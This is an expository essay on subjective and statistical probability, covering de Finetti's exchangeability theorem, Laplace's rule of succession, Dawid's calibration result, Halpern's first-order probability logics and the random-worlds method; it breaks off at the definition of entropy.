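The hardest cases for subjectivism are probabilities that look like facts of nature. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, gives the example of the probability that an atom of a certain uranium isotope decays within a year, which anyone can calculate from figures in a physics textbook. Ramsey accepted two concepts of probability, one for such cases and one for belief, but de Finetti did not. He explained the apparent objectivity by arguing that people who start with different M's and treat the events as exchangeable will come to agree once they have seen enough of them. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, calls this a solution to David Hume's problem of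 induction, the question of why the past should be any guide to the future. That is too generous, because agent A's beliefs are exchangeable too, and A could watch a million birds fail to fly and still expect the next one to fly with probability 0.9. Learning requires an M that gives some weight to frequencies near the observed one.

### Two balls in an urn

*Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) notes that the infinite sequence is open to the same complaint as von Mises' theory. For finite sequences, the theorem can fail. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and we draw both. "Red then black" and "black then red" each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, and the two balls cannot have the same colour. But a mixture of coins gives two draws of the same colour probability ∫[θ² + (1 − θ)²] dM(θ), where θ is the chance of red.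 Since θ² + (1 − θ)² is never below 1/2, this probability is at least 1/2 for every M, so no mixture can represent the draws.

This is because seeing one red ball makes another less likely, whereas in a mixture of coins a success can never make the next success less likely. The four birds were like the balls in this respect when the total was known to be three.

The theorem also has an exact finite version, for which Zabell gives a simple proof. Any exchangeable beliefs about n birds are equivalent to choosing an urn at random and drawing all its balls without replacement. There are n + 1 urns, each holding n balls, with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n of them red. The probability of choosing the urn with k red balls is the person's degree of belief that exactly k birds fly. This version involves no chances or infinite sequences, so it is more useful to a subjectivist thinking about an actual flock.

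Coins are still a good approximation when the birds in question are a small part of a large population. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved that if n observations are exchangeable, the distribution of the first k is within

2ck/n

of some mixture of independent, identically distributed observations, where c is the number of possible values (two, for flying or not). The distance here is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For ten birds out of 1,000, the bound is 2 × 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.04, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.02. If there are infinitely many possible values, the bound becomes k(k − 1)/n. Diaconis and Freedman also showed that the error really can shrink this slowly, so nobody will find a bound with a better rate.

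Their proof compares drawing balls with and without replacement. If half the balls are red, two draws with replacement are both red with probability 0.25. Without replacement, the probability is 0 for an urn of two balls, 0.222 for ten and 0.2497 for 1,000.

### Ninety successes in a hundred trials

The theorem turns prediction into a calculation once a person has chosen M. Pierre-Simon Laplace, working in the eighteenth century, treated all values of θ as equally likely. After r successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is then

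(r + 1)/(n + 2),

which is Laplace's rule of succession. For 90 flying birds out of 100, it comes from dividing the probability of 91 successes and 10 failures in a given order by the probability of the 90 successes and 10 failures already seen:

∫θ⁹¹(1 − θ)¹⁰ dθ / ∫θ⁹⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰ dθ = 91/102 ≈ 0.892.

The integral of θ^a(1 − θ)^b from 0 to 1 is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, so most factors cancel in the ratio of integrals that gives the rule. After three successes in three trials, the rule gives 4/5, just as Carnap's method did for Opus in a flock of only four. Zabell explains this agreement, which had surprised earlier writers. Under Laplace's assumption, every number of successes among the first n trials is equally probable, so Laplace's and Carnap's methods give identical beliefs about those trials.

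Laplace's most ridiculed use of the rule was to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises. Critics seldom quote his next sentence, where he says the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days. The rule was meant only for people who know nothing except the count.

The equal weights are the weak point, but much less depends on them than it seems. A formula in de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) covers every exchangeable believer. After r successes and s failures, the probability of another success is

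(r + 1) / (r + 1 + (s + 1)q),

where q is how probable the person initially thought r successes in r + s + 1 trials, divided by how probable they thought r + 1 successes. With 90 successes and 10 failures, this is 91/(91 + 11q). Anyone who initially thought 90 out of 101 about as likely as 91 out of 101 has a q near 1 and gets about 0.892. For agent A, q is 91/99 and the answer is 0.9, as it always is for A. B gets no answer, having given both totals probability zero.

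A sceptic who uses the rule (r + 1)/(n + 10) starts at 0.1, while Laplace starts at 0.5. After 90 successes in 100 trials, the sceptic's estimate is 0.827 and Laplace's is 0.892. After 9,000 successes in 10,000 trials, their estimates are 0.899 and 0.900.

Generalisations are harder to confirm. If 100 birds from a population of 10,000 have all flown, Laplace's assumption makes the probability that all 10,000 fly only 101/10,001, about 1%. For an infinite population the probability is zero, however many birds have flown. Many philosophers concluded that probability could not explain induction. Zabell replies, convincingly, that spreading belief evenly over all values of θ gives probability zero to θ being exactly 1, so the person had ruled out the generalisation before seeing any birds. If they instead give 0.1 to "all birds fly" and spread the other 0.9 evenly, seeing 100 birds fly raises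 the 0.1 to about 0.92.

### Expecting to be right about the frequencies

All of this concerns the frequencies people expect. Forecasters can also compare their probabilities with the frequencies that occur. If they are well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days for which they announced a 30% probability of rain. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that their forecasts will be well calibrated in the long run.

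The theorem does not require exchangeability. Suppose we choose a test set of days, deciding whether to include each day using only information available before its outcome. As the set grows, the difference between the share of rainy days in it and the average forecast for those days goes to zero, with probability one according to the forecaster. This happens because the forecaster's expected error is zero given everything known the day before, so errors don't tend to accumulate in one direction. Under the forecaster's probabilities, the standard deviation of the average error over 1,000 days is at most 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016.

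Feedback is essential, because if B had to announce all 100 forecasts in advance, B would say 0.9 every time while being certain that the proportion would be 0 or 1. With feedback, B says 0.9 for the first bird and then 1 or 0 for each of the other 99, and expects to be right about all 99.

The forecaster can be certain of this and still be wrong. If only 20% of birds fly, A will keep saying 0.9 forever, still certain that the record will improve. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a coherent person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person also expects to be perfectly calibrated, and will probably be disappointed within a few days. Even well-calibrated forecasts may not be useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day will be well calibrated, but the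 forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Dawid found the theorem disturbing. Suppose it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The sensible reaction is to start saying 20% on such days, but a coherent forecaster has already taken the past record into account, so correcting the forecast is incoherent. Coherence also requires the forecaster to give probability zero to lasting miscalibration, even though it happens to real forecasters. Dawid wondered whether some coherent set of beliefs could avoid this conflict by adjusting to the forecaster's own record, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

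Kadane answered that the theorem describes a forecaster who has decided in advance how to respond to every possible future discovery, which no human can do. In that case, a real forecaster who adjusts after a bad record is revising beliefs that were never fully worked out. This seems the right way to read the result, but it means that coherence doesn't guarantee that anyone's probabilities match the frequencies in the world, so forecasters have to check.

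### What justifies treating individuals alike

These arguments depend mostly on exchangeability, so it matters what justifies assuming it. For a strict subjectivist, exchangeability is a personal judgement that needs no further basis. Zabell says that observing events resembles drawing balls from an urn exactly to the extent that we judge the events exchangeable.

A judgment of exchangeability can still be reasonable or unreasonable. Treating birds as exchangeable means believing that their names and the order in which they appear carry no information about whether they fly. That is reasonable for 100 unfamiliar birds of unknown species, but not if we know that the first 60 are swallows and the other 40 are ostriches. Even then, the swallows may be exchangeable with one another.

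Critics suspect that de Finetti explains chance with a judgement that depends on it, because people treat coin tosses as exchangeable on the grounds that they already believe the coin has the same chance of landing heads every time. The two-ball urn partly answers this objection. Its second draw depends entirely on the first, yet the draws are exchangeable because ignorance of their order is enough to make them so. But ignorance does not make the predictions good, and on this point the critics have a stronger case.

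Dawid's paper contains a test of whether a forecaster's beliefs match observed frequencies. Suppose that rain follows a rainy day 80% of the time and a dry day 20% of the time, so that in the long run half of all days are rainy. A forecaster who treats days as exchangeable and uses Laplace's rule will end up forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day, and will be well calibrated over all days. But on the days after rain, it rains 80% of the time. The forecaster was certain that this would not happen, because under exchangeability yesterday's weather does not change the probability of rain today once the overall frequency is known.

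Schwarz objects that reasonable people don't start with exchangeable beliefs, because they give some weight to patterns. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 20 tosses, starting with heads. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 11/22, or 0.5, on the next toss. Someone who initially gave probability 0.001 to strict alternation starting with heads, and the rest to a fair coin, is now 99.9% sure of the alternation and expects heads. This is plainly more sensible than following Laplace's rule, and the person's beliefs were never exchangeable, since they thought the alternating sequence far more probable than a jumbled one with the same ten heads.

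A subjectivist can reply that exchangeability is a good approximation for coins as long as no pattern shows up, and that the assumption can be weakened when one does. *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021) mentions a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for sequences in which each result depends on the one before, which would suit the rain example. But the forecaster has to use the data to choose between the versions, because coherence does not settle the choice. In a later essay, *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, Dawid admits to having been "enormously influenced" by de Finetti, yet takes seriously the complaint that a theory of personal belief needs something further if it is to be more than a branch of psychology.

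## How can one logic state both kinds of probability?

To compare someone's beliefs with observed frequencies, as Dawid's test of a forecaster does, we need a language with room for both. First-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is", has no probabilities at all. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman suggested in 1988 that statistics could be added in the form

for every x, P(Fly(x) | Bird(x)) > 0.9.

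On this reading, "90% of birds fly" would mean "for every x, if x is a bird, believe to degree 0.9 that x flies". Suppose there are ten birds. Someone who knows that Opus can't fly, and knows nothing about the other nine, must reject the statement about beliefs, because they believe to degree 0 that Opus flies. They may still accept that 90% of birds fly. Someone who has watched all ten birds and seen every one except Opus fly will accept that 90% of birds fly. But they believe to degree 1 that each of the nine flies and to degree 0 that Opus does, so they have no belief of degree 0.9 about whether any particular bird flies.

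The translation also fails in the other direction. For each bird, agent B believed to degree 0.9 that it flies, but B was certain that the proportion of birds that fly was not 90%.

In *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, from a 1988 workshop, Bacchus (2013) rejects Cheeseman's reply that the exceptions disappear once we condition on more knowledge. Learning that Opus is an ostrich explains why Opus can't fly, but the statement is about the probability given only that Opus is a bird, which is still low. Attaching the 0.9 to the whole sentence "all birds fly" also fails, since anyone more than 10% sure that a flightless bird exists must give that sentence less than 0.9. The problem is that "90% of birds fly" is about a randomly chosen bird, and "for every x" involves no random choice.

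Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl ran into the same trouble when they interpreted the rules of thumb "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" as beliefs close to 1 about every individual. Suppose "close to 1" means at least 0.99. Penguins are birds, so the probability that Opus is a flightless penguin cannot exceed the probability that Opus is a flightless bird, which is at most 0.01. Anyone who follows both rules must therefore give Opus being a penguin a probability of not much more than 0.01. Bacchus derived a weaker limit of about 0.5 and wrongly concluded that the rules also prevent a firm belief that penguins exist. Someone who is certain that exactly one of 1,000 birds is a penguin, has no idea which, and thinks the others all fly satisfies both rules. But that person's beliefs have to change on meeting the penguin, even though the statistic stays the same.

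### A number from an open sentence

In first-order logic, "x flies" is neither true nor false until something fixes x. Putting "for every x" in front gives a sentence that is true or false. The logic in Bacchus (2013), in *Lp*, has a second way to fix the variable, which gives a number. Square brackets with a subscript x stand for the share of individuals that satisfy the condition inside them, so

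[Fly(x)]ₓ = 0.75

is true if three of four birds fly. (Newer papers, including Weitkämper's, write ‖Fly(x)‖ₓ.) For a domain that contains more than birds, there is a conditional version:

[Fly(x) | Bird(x)]ₓ = [Fly(x) and Bird(x)]ₓ / [Bird(x)]ₓ.

Measuring the share of individuals that satisfy "if x is a bird, x flies" instead would be a mistake, because in logic everything that isn't a bird satisfies that condition. In a garden with 96 worms and four birds, one of which flies, 97% of the animals satisfy it, although only 25% of the birds fly.

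The brackets produce numbers, which we can compare, add and multiply. Bacchus's examples include "more politicians are lawyers than engineers" and the claim that men's heights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 177 cm and a standard deviation of 13 cm. Proportions can also contain other proportions. In *Using First-Order Probability Logic for the Construction of Bayesian Networks*, Bacchus (2013) defines a fair coin as one that lands heads in 49% to 51% of its tosses, and can then write that 95% of coins are fair.

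The brackets can also bind two variables at once, which gives the share of ordered pairs that satisfy a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the example of a vase with five black and four white marbles. The share of pairs in which the first marble is black and the second is white is 5/9 × 4/9 = 20/81. This corresponds to drawing with replacement, because the pairs include each marble paired with itself. If we condition on the two marbles being different, 72 pairs remain and the share becomes 20/72.

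This logic can't usefully express "Tweety flies with probability 0.9". The expression would be [Fly(Tweety)]ₓ = 0.9, but "Tweety flies" contains no x for the brackets to vary. The share of choices of x that satisfy the condition is therefore 1 if Tweety flies and 0 otherwise, so the expression is false however many birds fly. Every other complete sentence also gets a share of 0 or 1, so Bacchus has to obtain degrees of belief from outside the logic, by a rule of direct inference.

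### Halpern's three types

In *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, Halpern sorts such logics into three types by where they put the probability. Each type has its own kind of structure, a mathematical object in which every formula of the logic is either true or false. One example can illustrate all three. Five people, Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve, face an epidemic with three possible outcomes.

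| World | Who falls ill | Proportion ill | Weight of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Ann | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Moderate | Ann, Ben, Cal | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Severe | Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee | 0.8 | 0.12 |

A Type 1 structure consists of a domain, a specification of who has which properties and relations, and a weight for each individual, with the weights adding up to 1. The truth condition is:

[φ(x)]ₓ ≥ q is true if the individuals that satisfy φ have a total weight of at least q.

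Each row of the table, with a weight of 1/5 for each person, is a Type 1 structure. The formula [Ill(x)]ₓ > 0.6 is true in the severe row, where the ill people have a total weight of 0.8, and false in the other two.

The individuals' weights need not be equal. Suppose one urn holds a single black ball and another holds nine white ones. Someone who picks an urn at random and then a ball from it will draw black half the time, although only a tenth of the balls are black. A weight of 1/2 for the black ball and 1/18 for each white one represents this procedure. A Type 1 probability is therefore a relative frequency only if the weights are equal. Keeping equal weights and counting pairs of an urn and a ball from it, as a reviewer of Halpern's paper would have preferred, still gives 1/10 here, because only one of the ten pairs contains a black ball.

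A Type 2 structure puts the weights on possible worlds instead of individuals, as with the four birds and their sixteen worlds:

P(φ) ≥ q is true if the worlds in which φ is true have a total weight of at least q.

Ben falls ill in the moderate and severe worlds, so P(Ill(Ben)) = 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.5, and the formula P(Ill(Ben)) ≥ 0.4 is true. The same formula for Dee is false, since Dee falls ill only in the severe world, which has probability 0.12. Cheeseman's formula also belongs to this type, so it is a legitimate statement of what someone believes about each bird, but not a statistic.

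A Type 3 structure has weights on the individuals and weights on the worlds, so one formula can contain both kinds of probability. An example from Weitkämper gives a probability of at least 10% to the claim that over 60% of people will fall ill before the year is over:

P([Ill(x)]ₓ > 0.6) ≥ 0.1.

We evaluate the formula from the inside out. The proportion is above 0.6 only in the severe world (in the moderate one it is exactly 0.6). That world has weight 0.12, which is at least 0.1, so the formula is true. Health authorities need statements like this because they often decide in advance to act, for example by closing schools, once a certain percentage of people are infected. They want to know how likely infections are to reach that percentage.

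The order of the two operators matters. Reversing it gives

[P(Ill(x)) ≥ 0.1]ₓ > 0.6,

which means that more than 60% of people each have at least a 10% probability of falling ill. This is true in the example too, because it holds for everyone but Eve. But suppose instead that exactly one of the five will fall ill, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each person then has a probability of 0.2, so the reversed formula is true, while the original is false because the proportion is certain to be 0.2.

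### Writing down Ramsey's rule

A Type 3 language can also state principles that connect the two kinds of probability. Ramsey's rule, applied to Tweety, becomes

for every r, P(Fly(Tweety) | [Fly(x)]ₓ = r) = r.

The definition of a Type 3 structure doesn't guarantee this. In the epidemic example, the corresponding formula for Ben is false, because Ben is certain to be ill given that the proportion is 0.6. The user can add the rule as an assumption or leave it out.

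Halpern proved that, in certain structures, the degree of belief that a named individual has a property equals the proportion of individuals that have it exactly when Ramsey's rule holds. In these structures, the worlds agree about which individuals have which properties and differ only in which individual the name refers to. Suppose the person who has watched all ten birds and seen nine of them fly doesn't know which one is called Tweety. They know whether each bird flies, so they have no belief of 0.9 about any bird they can point to. But if the name is equally likely to belong to any of the ten, they believe to degree 0.9 that Tweety flies, as in Kyburg's argument for direct inference.

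The theorem is almost immediate, because the proportion is the same in every world, so there is only one value of r to check. It fails without the restriction. Agent B's beliefs are exchangeable, so they satisfy Ramsey's rule, but B's present belief of 0.9 doesn't equal the proportion in either world B considers possible, since all the birds fly in one and none in the other.

### A warning about the numbers

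Carnap and Halpern numbered the two kinds of probability in opposite orders, which Weitkämper calls somewhat unfortunate. In *Bayesian Logic Programs*, Kersting and De Raedt cite Halpern but swap his labels, using "type I" for degrees of belief and "type II" for statistics.

| Source | Relative frequency | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Carnap | probability₂ | probability₁ (as degree of confirmation) |
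| Halpern | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| Kersting and De Raedt | type II | type I |

Most later papers on statistical relational models follow Halpern, but it is safer to check whether a paper assigns probabilities to individuals or to worlds.

### Which of these logics have complete axiom systems?

A formula is valid if it is true in every structure of the relevant type. For example, [Fly(x)]ₓ + [not Fly(x)]ₓ = 1 is valid for Type 1. An axiom system consists of starting formulas and rules for deriving others from them. It is sound if every formula it yields is valid, and complete if it yields all the valid ones. Ordinary first-order logic has a sound and complete axiom system, so a computer can list all the logic's valid formulas by generating every possible proof.

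Bacchus and Halpern each found complete systems for domains whose size has a fixed upper limit. If there are at most four birds, and flying is the only property, each world fits one of a small number of patterns. A statement about probabilities is then a statement about finitely many numbers, which the usual axioms of arithmetic can handle. Bacchus also let the probabilities come from any ordered number system that obeys the basic laws of arithmetic, not just from the real numbers. A complete set of axioms for the reals would have severely limited what the logic could express.

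The limit on the domain's size is essential. Requiring only that the domain be finite isn't enough, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no computer can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite domain, and Halpern's logics contain all of those sentences. The problem is much worse if infinite domains are also allowed. Martín Abadi and Halpern proved that Type 1 then has no complete system if the language has even one relation between pairs of individuals, such as "x is a parent of y". For Type 2, one property, such as "x flies", is enough. Type 3 includes both logics, so it has no complete system either.

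Validity becomes undecidable with a smaller vocabulary in Type 2 than in Type 1 because properties in Type 2 can vary across worlds. In a Type 1 structure, a single property only splits the individuals into those that have it and those that don't, and only the total weight of each group matters. A computer can decide validity for Type 1 if the language has only properties and no equality sign. In a Type 2 structure, each bird has its own set of worlds in which it flies, so "x flies" is a table with a row for each bird and a column for each world. A relation such as "parent of" gives Type 1 a similar table, with individuals as both rows and columns.

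Such a table can encode arithmetic. *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) describes the construction for Type 2. The construction divides the worlds into an infinite grid of events with positive probabilities and treats the rows as the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Any set of pairs of whole numbers then corresponds to one event, which covers the matching squares of the grid. Formulas can pick out the next row by comparing the probabilities of events, for instance by requiring one to be half as probable as another. Once formulas can refer to sets of pairs, they can define addition and multiplication. A complete axiom system would therefore yield a list of all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

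Speranski and Grefenshtein proved that validity in these logics is exactly as hard to determine if we ban adding and multiplying probabilities and allow only comparisons between them. Banning variables that stand for numbers, such as r in Ramsey's "for every r", makes the problem easier, but there is still no complete system.

A more successful restriction limits how formulas can compare individuals. *Monodic Fragments of Probabilistic First-order Logic* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) studies Type 2 formulas that have no variables for numbers and in which each statement about probabilities leaves at most one individual unspecified. This allows "x is ill with probability at least 0.1" but not "x is more likely to be ill than y". The fragment has a complete axiom system, slightly modified from the one Halpern gave for bounded domains. It is also decidable, meaning that a computer can always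 determine whether a formula is valid, if the non-probabilistic part of the language comes from one of several well-known decidable fragments of first-order logic.

Both conditions are necessary. If variables for numbers were allowed, someone could write "for every x there is a y that is half as likely to be ill". If Ann's probability of being ill is 0.5, there must be people with probabilities of 0.25, 0.125 and so on without end, so the domain must be infinite. But Jung and colleagues point out that the restriction also prevents their fragment from expressing "children are more likely to use a smartphone than their parents", which a social scientist might well want to say. The fragment also loses its good behaviour if an equality sign is added.

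### Description logics

Description logics are restricted versions of first-order logic for defining classes, such as "patients who have a fever", and stating how they are related. Engineers use them for medical vocabularies and similar collections of terms, so they need programs that always reach an answer.

Carsten Lutz and Lutz Schröder, two of Jung's co-authors, had earlier added subjective probabilities to these logics. The resulting logics can describe classes such as "patients who have hepatitis with probability at least 0.8", where the probability is of Type 2. Each such condition concerns one patient at a time, so these logics fall within the decidable fragment. Jung and colleagues give this as the reason they are so much easier to compute with than Type 2 logic in general. Deciding whether a set of statements is consistent is typically ExpTime-complete for these logics, which means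 a program can always finish, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the input.

*Towards Statistical Reasoning in Description Logics over Finite Domains* (Peñaloza and Potyka, 2017) extends the description logic ALC with statistical statements such as "between 85% and 90% of birds fly". It interprets them by counting the members of a finite domain, without weights. If at least 85% of birds fly and no penguin does, at most 15% of birds are penguins. This limit cannot be lowered, because in a domain with 100 birds, 85 of which fly, the other 15 could all be penguins. In the same way, if between 1% and 3% of patients have flu and between 90% and 95% of those have a fever, at least 0.9% of patients have a fever.

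Deciding whether such statistics are consistent is harder. Peñaloza and Potyka gave a method for the simpler logic EL, which has no "not". It treats the number of individuals with each combination of properties as an unknown whole number and checks whether any numbers fit all the percentages. The method is slow because the number of combinations doubles with each added property, and they found no upper bound on the problem's difficulty for full ALC. (Lutz and Schröder had sketched a proof, in an unpublished appendix, that a version with weights on the individuals is ExpTime-complete.) If every EL statement gives only a minimum, such as "at least 90% of birds fly", the statements are always consistent, because a domain with one individual who belongs to every class satisfies them all. A program can then quickly compute the minimum share of the population that must belong to a given class.

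A small change in the percentages can imply that a group has no members. Suppose that between 40% and 50% of the patients on a certain drug develop a rash, that between 50% and 60% develop a fever, and that the two symptoms always occur together. Then exactly 50% develop both. Lowering the upper limit for the rash to 49.9% leaves no percentage that fits both ranges, so the statements can be true only if nobody takes the drug. Peñaloza and Potyka show this with abstract classes, but the same thing could happen to a hospital that rounds its figures. The program would report no contradiction and would conclude that nobody takes the drug.

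## How can degrees of belief be computed from a body of statistics?

A logic with both kinds of probability can express that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and that Eric has jaundice. These statements do not imply that Eric has hepatitis with probability 0.8, because a Type 3 structure can give the possible worlds any weights. The random-worlds method, which Bacchus and colleagues developed in the 1990s, instead gives every world the same weight.

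The user writes down everything they know in a knowledge base, which can contain statistics, general laws, rules of thumb and facts about individuals. The argument for weighting all worlds equally is that any reason to favour one over another would already be in the knowledge base. This is the principle of indifference, which goes back to Jacob Bernoulli and Laplace. It also makes the method a form of what Williamson calls objective Bayesianism, the view that two people with the same background knowledge should have the same degrees of belief.

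### Ten patients

Suppose the domain contains ten people, and the vocabulary consists of two properties, jaundice and hepatitis, and the name "Eric". A world specifies who has jaundice, who has hepatitis and which of the ten people is Eric, so there are 2^10 × 2^10 × 10 = 10,485,760 worlds. The doctor knows that five people have jaundice, that four of those five have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. To count the worlds that fit, we multiply:

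- 252 ways to choose the five people with jaundice,
- 5 ways to choose the one among them who doesn't have hepatitis,
- 32 ways for the other five people to have hepatitis or not,
- 5 ways to choose which of the jaundiced people is Eric.

This gives 201,600 worlds. Eric has hepatitis in 252 × 5 × 32 × 4 = 161,280 of them, and 161,280/201,600 = 0.8.

The 252, the 5 and the 32 cancel. In every arrangement of illnesses, the name "Eric" is equally likely to belong to any of the five jaundiced people, four of whom have hepatitis. This is Kyburg's argument for direct inference, except that here it follows from the equal weights. Other facts in the knowledge base would not change the result if they did not mention Eric, because they would change only the number of arrangements.

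In general, for a domain of N individuals,

degree of belief in a statement = (worlds where the knowledge base and the statement are both true) / (worlds where the knowledge base is true).

### Large domains and small tolerances

People rarely know N, only that it is large, so the method takes the value that this fraction approaches as N grows. But "80% of people own a phone" can be exactly true only if N is a multiple of five. For every other N, no world fits the statistic and the fraction is 0/0. People who quote such a figure don't mean it to be exact anyway. Bacchus and colleagues therefore write "approximately 80%", meaning within some small tolerance τ of 80%. Each statistic can have its own tolerance, since some come from better data than others.

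The degree of belief is then a double limit:

Pr(statement | knowledge base) = lim (τ → 0) lim (N → ∞) of the fraction above.

The domain has to grow before the tolerances shrink. If we fixed N and shrank the tolerances first, only the worlds with exactly 80% would remain, and the number of individuals counted would again have to be a multiple of five.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the worlds that fit what we know include some where three of four jaundiced people have hepatitis and others where five of six do. If we group the worlds that differ only in which jaundiced person is Eric, the fraction of worlds in each group where Eric has hepatitis equals the proportion of jaundiced people in that group who have it, which lies between 0.75 and 0.85. The overall degree of belief is a weighted average of these fractions, so it lies in the same range. As the tolerance shrinks, the range narrows toward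 0.8.

Grove, Halpern and Koller add in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* that the limit is typically a very good approximation even for moderately large domains. If the doctor knows there are exactly seven patients, the doctor can count the worlds of size seven instead of taking a limit.

Tolerances also give a meaning to rules of thumb. "Birds typically fly" becomes "the share of birds that fly is approximately 1", which allows exceptions as long as they are a negligible share of all birds. In a lottery where exactly one ticket wins and the number of tickets is large but unknown, the degree of belief that any particular ticket wins is 0, and the degree of belief that some ticket wins is 1. Some earlier systems for reasoning with rules of thumb could not reach both conclusions.

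### Why Eric's height doesn't matter

Suppose the doctor also knows that Eric is tall. The argument from the name now fails, because "Eric" can only refer to a tall person, and the share of tall jaundiced patients who have hepatitis varies from world to world.

Bacchus and colleagues use a different symmetry here. They hold everything else fixed, including who is tall, who has jaundice and who Eric is, and vary only which four of the five jaundiced people have hepatitis. Eric has hepatitis in four of the five possible choices, so the degree of belief that he has it is still 0.8.

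For this to work, each hepatitis statistic in the knowledge base must concern a class that contains either all of the jaundiced patients or none of them, and the knowledge base must not mention hepatitis anywhere else. Changing which jaundiced patients have hepatitis, but not how many, then leaves every statistic unchanged. More specific statistics therefore take precedence. If at most 5% of all patients have hepatitis, that figure does not affect the degree of belief that Eric has it, because the class of all patients contains all the jaundiced ones. If nearly all patients with both jaundice and fever have hepatitis, and Eric has a fever, the degree of belief rises to 1, and his height is still irrelevant.

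Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class is thus a theorem for such cases. The theorem also covers exceptions. Suppose that birds typically fly and are typically warm-blooded, that penguins typically don't fly, and that yellow things are typically easy to see. The theorem then implies that Tweety, a yellow penguin, doesn't fly but is warm-blooded and easy to see. Several earlier systems could not draw the last two conclusions, because they stopped applying other generalisations to penguins once penguins were exceptional in one respect.

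The method also handles the artificial class "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, or Eric" without a special rule against such classes. The hepatitis rate in that class is already close to zero in nearly every large world that fits the knowledge base, so adding this statistic excludes almost no worlds and the answer stays at 0.8. The Tay-Sachs rate for two populations combined does exclude worlds, and the method uses it to give 0.02 for a baby from either population.

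But the symmetry argument about height is less safe than the one about the name. The name argument requires only that the believer has no reason to link the name to one jaundiced person rather than another. The height argument also requires that height and hepatitis be unrelated, which equal weights guarantee but exchangeability does not. Someone who suspected that tall people get hepatitis more often could have exchangeable beliefs and still treat Eric's height as evidence. That suspicion would affect the computed degree of belief only if it were added to the knowledge base.

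Statistics about a narrower class can matter even when nobody knows whether the individual belongs to it. Suppose 90% of birds chirp, 20% of moody magpies chirp, and Tweety is a magpie of unknown mood. Theories based on reference classes would normally give a degree of belief of 0.9 that Tweety chirps, since Tweety is not known to be moody. The random-worlds method gives a lower value because Tweety could be moody, about 0.83 if the vocabulary contains nothing else. The lower value seems right, because answering 0.9 amounts to assuming that few magpies are moody.

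### Fred's two classes

Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. The heart disease rate is 15% among people with high cholesterol and 9% among heavy smokers. Bacchus and colleagues prove a formula for the case in which the person in question is the only member of both classes. Suppose that each group has 100 people, that 15 of those with high cholesterol and nine of the heavy smokers get heart disease, and that only Fred is in both groups.

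If Fred gets heart disease, the remaining cases are 14 of the other 99 people with high cholesterol and 8 of the other 99 smokers. If he doesn't, they are 15 of the 99 and 9 of the 99. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people from n, the two possibilities have

C(99, 14) × C(99, 8) worlds and C(99, 15) × C(99, 9) worlds,

and these are in the ratio 15 × 9 to 85 × 91, or 135 to 7,735. Fred's probability is therefore 135/7,870, or about 0.017. For rates a and b in general, it is

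ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

This is Dempster's rule of combination, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had proposed for combining independent pieces of evidence. The theorem requires that the overlap be a single individual or a negligible part of both classes, that the definitions of the classes not mention heart disease or Fred, and that the rates not be 1 in one class and 0 in the other.

The formula gives sensible answers for some questions. If 80% of Quakers and 80% of Republicans were pacifists, someone who was both, such as Richard Nixon, would be a pacifist with probability 0.94, because the two affiliations would be independent evidence of pacifism. If only 50% of Republicans were pacifists, the probability would be 0.8, the same as for Quakers in general.

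But 0.017 is much too low for Fred, since it implies that a heavy smoker with high cholesterol is far less likely to get heart disease than a typical heavy smoker. The formula is the same as Pollock's with the rate in the wider population set to one half. Compared with a 50% baseline, both 15% and 9% are evidence against heart disease. With a more realistic baseline of 5%, Pollock's formula gave 0.25. The condition about overlap is also badly wrong here, since many people smoke heavily and have high cholesterol.

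Sometimes there is no answer. Suppose that Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't, so the two rates are approximately 1 and approximately 0, and that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. With tolerances τ₁ for Quakers and τ₂ for Republicans, the odds that Nixon is a pacifist are about τ₂ to τ₁. The result depends on which tolerance shrinks faster, so the limit does not exist. Bacchus and colleagues argue that this correctly reflects missing information about which rule has fewer exceptions. If the user treats the rules as equally strict by giving them the same tolerance, the answer is 1/2.

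Grove and colleagues mention that one could report an interval when the fraction keeps oscillating as N grows. An interval would not help in the Nixon example, because its ends would also depend on the tolerances. A doctor with two conflicting rules of thumb still has to decide something, but I agree with the method's designers that no number is justified here.

### Maximum entropy

Counting worlds directly soon becomes impractical, but there is a shortcut when the vocabulary contains only names and properties, with no relations between individuals. With k properties, each individual belongs to one of 2^k types. With "bird" and "black", for instance, the types are black birds, other birds, other black animals and everything else. Each world then has a proportion p for each type, and the entropy of the world is

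H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

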